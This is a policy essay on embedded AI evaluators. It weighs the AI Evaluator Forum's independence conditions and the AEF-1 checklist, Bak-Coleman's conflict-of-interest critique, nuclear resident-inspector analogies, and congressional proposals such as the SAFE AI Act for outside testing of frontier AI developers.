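An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with continuing access, rather than receiving a finished model for a week or two. In September 2026 the heads of five companies called for this arrangement on the social network X: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments in November.

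The calls left open what the outsiders could see and whom they could tell. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) takes up the question of how to make the results useful. On 18 September a network of private evaluators published its own answer as an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the number later passed 200. They set five conditions:

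1. Evaluators should be independent, control what they write, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. A developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. Developers may remove sensitive details before publication, but only for limited reasons and within a time limit. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the company's board.
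4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will continue if their findings are unwelcome.
5. Evaluators should have the access that a developer gives its own senior risk staff, including systems, offices and private conversations with employees. Customers' sensitive data would be an exception.

These terms would ease some of the problems that short deadlines and selected checkpoints cause for government testers. An embedded evaluator could watch a model change during training and ask the engineers directly why a test had failed. The signatories could not make any developer accept the terms, though, and wrote that such conditions should become standard and enforceable. They also described embedding as a complement to other kinds of outside oversight.

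As an example of suitable terms, they pointed to AEF-1, the Forum's standard and checklist for independent evaluations, which Transluce's *Governance* dates to 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 requires evaluators to be free of financial or organisational control by the developer they evaluate and to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, were early adopters.

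### The gaps in AEF-1

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher on technology and collective behaviour, has criticised the Forum in two blog posts. The earlier one, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluation groups, and staff move among all of them. He asked whether people would trust a safety group funded the same way by oil billionaires, and doubted that passing the money through a charity removes the donors' influence.

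People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. His second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, discusses what AEF-1 leaves out. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors while doing the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month or has an unsigned job offer could truthfully answer no. Many scientific journals also ask about earlier ties. *PNAS*, for instance, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

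He cites an assessment of Anthropic for which METR recorded no simultaneous employment, although one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. He also cites a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not show the earlier job.

The METR case is less damning than it looks, because Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own published disclosures, even though the checklist had no place for them. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts in general, which an honest evaluator would take to include a job offer. But a checklist is for people who are hurried or tempted to say as little as possible, so Bak-Coleman is right that the Forum should add a two-line question about the past four years and any current job talks.

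Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors is also sound. AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the assessor but does not expressly bar a rival developer from doing so. In 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which OpenAI later announced as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could keep assessing OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with American heart specialists' rules for writing treatment guidelines, which let an expert with ties to a competing drug maker join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations.

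Donors' conflicts of interest are harder to solve. Bak-Coleman complains that donors to evaluation groups can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Groups could publish their donors' names, and large donors could state whether they own shares in developers, which would at least let readers judge. Refusing the money may not be practical, because much of the private funding for AI safety comes from people who made fortunes in technology, and a group that refused all of it might have to close or turn to developers for funding. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of being invited back, which is true of any standard that lets developers choose who gets access.

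Bak-Coleman anticipated the objection that some donors have given their shares away and some former employees have sold theirs. He argued that the public has to judge the structure rather than individual intentions. Nobody from the Forum seems to have publicly answered his second post.

### Which of these rules suit government staff

The Forum wrote its conditions for private organisations, and some would change little at a government tester, since no developer owns UK AISI or pays its evaluators' salaries. Other conditions would be awkward to apply, especially the rule against other significant business with developers, because the British government buys AI services from companies whose models it tests.

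Disclosing the terms of access would suit government testers best. Publishing the testing agreements, with trade secrets removed, would show whether a developer can veto a report. A time limit on a developer's redactions would also help, but it would not have prevented the American halt on publication in June 2026, which the government's own officials ordered. For a public tester, the limit would also have to bind ministers and the White House, with an exception for classified details.

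Government testers could use AEF-1's checklist, with Bak-Coleman's additions, in their reports almost unchanged. Each report could record how many of the people who worked on it had been employed by a developer in the past four years, and whether any of them owned shares in a developer or were discussing a job with one. Numbers without names would usually be enough, and would spare individuals publicity and protect staff who come from the intelligence agencies.

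A developer can threaten a small nonprofit with a lawsuit or the loss of its funding, but a government evaluator has more to fear from being transferred or dismissed by superiors who dislike a finding. Government evaluators would therefore need a different kind of protection from retaliation, similar to what the law gives whistleblowers.

Giving government testers the same access as a developer's senior staff raises a privacy problem that private evaluators hardly have. A government official working inside OpenAI might see what millions of people had typed into ChatGPT, and other parts of the government might want that data. The exception for customers' data would have to be much stricter for government staff, probably with a legal ban on passing such data to the police or intelligence agencies.

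### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Embedded evaluation resembles the work of resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, began stationing inspectors there in the late 1970s. Each operating site normally has at least two. They are federal employees who live nearby, walk around the plant, read its records and watch the operators work. The owner must give them an office and immediate access, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC bars inspectors from owning shares in the companies that run the plants.

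An inspector can normally spend at most seven years at one plant, a limit meant to stop inspectors from growing too close to people they see every day. The NRC then moves the inspector to another plant or an office, so unlike the OPCW's limit on total service, this limit does not force anyone to look for work in the industry.

Nuclear plant owners pay fees that cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, but they do not choose their inspectors or set the inspectors' pay. Like the Gujarat trial, this arrangement suggests that industry money does less harm when the industry cannot use it to choose its inspectors.

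Inspectors who work on site can still miss a problem, and their agency can still fail to act. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The leak had gone on for years despite the plant's resident inspectors. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had driven much of that decision.

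Rotating inspectors would be harder with AI companies. The NRC can move inspectors among more than fifty sites, whose owners share a good deal of safety information. With about five frontier developers, an evaluator who finished a term at Anthropic might go next to OpenAI knowing Anthropic's plans. A seven-year term would also suit AI poorly, since a developer may replace its best model several times in one year. Two years might be enough to learn how a company works without growing too close to it, although nobody has tested this. Spending several months in an office job between companies would let some of the evaluator's confidential knowledge go out of date.

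The NRC can also back its inspectors by ordering a plant to shut. Private embedded evaluators have no such power behind them, and they would have no licence to suspend if a developer asked them to leave.

### A clearinghouse and an industry-funded watchdog

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh make the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. They want Congress to create a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect a fee from developers who opt in, and assign auditors to audits. Developers would pay for the system but would no longer choose their auditors.

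They propose private auditors because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so a government office that did the testing itself would be more open to partisan pressure. One of these decisions, *Loper Bright* (2024), ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The halt to CAISSI's reports in June 2026 gives their worry some support. But the government would also oversee the clearinghouse, and officials who wanted a friendly or hostile audit could try to influence the assignments. A published lottery among qualified auditors would make that harder.

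The opt-in fee is the proposal's biggest weakness. A developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, which plants in Gujarat could not legally do. Congress could discourage this, for instance by letting federal agencies buy only from companies that take part. The clearinghouse would also need rechecks, which government testers could do by repeating a share of the private audits, as the engineering colleges did. Government testers have access to classified knowledge that private auditors lack, and they would be checking reports by auditors who had not chosen their clients.

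Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed something similar in July 2026. According to Claims Journal (2026), independent technical experts would review models for a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. The body would develop tests with government agencies and national laboratories. He modeled it on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokerage firms, which works under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Firms that sell investments to the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so they cannot avoid its examiners by declining to pay. An AI version with the same requirement would have an advantage over an opt-in clearinghouse, but it would still need some protection against the industry's influence on its governing board.

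### Giving government testers a basis in law

A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have given CAISSI a formal role in law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Such a law would make it harder for a president to abolish the center or change its purpose by order. It would not by itself protect the center's right to publish or make developers cooperate.

The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out another weakness in a framework it reviewed that month. Developers would have to submit models to CAISSI before release, but CAISSI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed a deadline. The testing would therefore depend on the center having enough staff. With about thirty people, CAISSI could miss deadlines unintentionally, and a government that wanted to favour developers could leave posts empty.

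An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would put a compulsory federal testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. This would separate testing from the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth, but the programme would still be under the White House.

By December 2026 Congress had three broader proposals, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would both rely on independent verification organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally, and would let the commerce secretary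 block a release.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In it, Jacobs argued that no industry gets to police itself. The sponsors promise strong government oversight and due process, but the announcement does not mention limits on evaluators' past or future jobs, or any right to publish their findings. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once.

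Proposals disagree about whether private or government testers would be faster. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same new technology as the developers. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that an industry of private assessors would have to start almost from nothing, and that with only about five developers to cover, government testing could be both faster and more independent. The institute has the stronger case on commercial independence while there are so few developers, because a private verifier with five possible clients can hardly afford to lose one. Where political pressure is the main worry, private verifiers have an advantage, because a White House official could order CAISI to keep quiet but would have less control over a nonprofit.

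The bills could have government evaluators do the tests that need secret knowledge, and have private evaluators repeat the rest and publish the results. This would cost more, and developers would have to deal with two sets of evaluators.

### Which inspectorate rules could transfer

If a law made testing compulsory, governments would also need to consider what developers should get in return. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates have detailed bargains of this kind, but their rules are designed for many inspectors, slow preparation and a duty to let inspectors in.

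| Inspectorate rule | Possible version for AI | Main obstacle | Could it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved lists | Developers see evaluators' names in advance | Intelligence agencies may refuse to name their staff | Yes, if testing is compulsory |
| Time-limited objections | Developers have 30 days to object | Developers can now refuse the whole test | Yes, if testing is compulsory |
| No removal after notice | The team is final once a test is due | Developers control release dates | Partly |
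| Bars on recent employees | Evaluators do not test a former employer's models for two years | Few other people have the skills | Yes, in a narrow form |
| Own equipment | Testers run their own tests on their own computers | Developers will not hand over closed models | Partly |
| Fixed terms | Evaluators change developer every two years | They may carry secrets to a rival | Partly |

Lists of evaluators, and developers' objections to them, would have to come well before any test. Testers sometimes get only a week with a model, so a 30-day dispute over one evaluator could use up all the available time. Developers could review the whole list once a year. An evaluator they had not rejected by the deadline could test any model that year, and a developer could object later only by showing a conflict of interest, such as job talks with a competitor.

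The rule against removing inspectors after notice works because the OPCW announces the visit. In AI testing, the developer tells the tester when a model is nearly ready, so a developer that disliked the team scheduled for next month could move the release forward or delay it. A law could require developers to give notice a fixed time before release and bar changes to the tester's team from that day. It would also have to cover models that a company uses internally without releasing them, as the SAFE AI Act draft does.

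A tester could adopt the bar on recent employees immediately, without a new law. How much the bar would weaken the tester depends heavily on its scope. For example, a tester might have 30 evaluators, including three who left each of four developers in the past two years. If it bars them only from testing their former employer's models, 27 evaluators are available to test any one developer's models. If it bars them from testing all four developers' models, only 18 are available, and the 12 excluded may include most of the people who know how such models work.

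The heart specialists' rule suggests a compromise. Former employees of a rival could attack the model but would not decide how serious a finding is or write the summary, because favouritism would be easiest to hide at those stages. Former employees of the developer would take no part in the evaluation. The IAEA and the OPCW offer little guidance on how long these restrictions should last, because their closest rule concerns nationality, which rarely changes. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on what independence and qualifications the office should require.

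Testers would need to run copies of the models on government computers to use their own software, as the IAEA uses its own detectors. Foreign intelligence services would target a copy of the best model in the world, and the government would share the blame if it were stolen. Testers could reasonably settle for running their tests on the developer's servers and repeating some of them on the public version.

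A limit on total service, like the OPCW's, would push evaluators towards jobs at developers. A limit like the NRC's avoids this, but secrets could still pass between rivals. Testers could reduce that risk by moving people between subjects rather than companies, for example from attacking OpenAI's safeguards to measuring how much several companies' models help with chemistry. The evaluators would still meet some of the same engineers, but less often and about different work.
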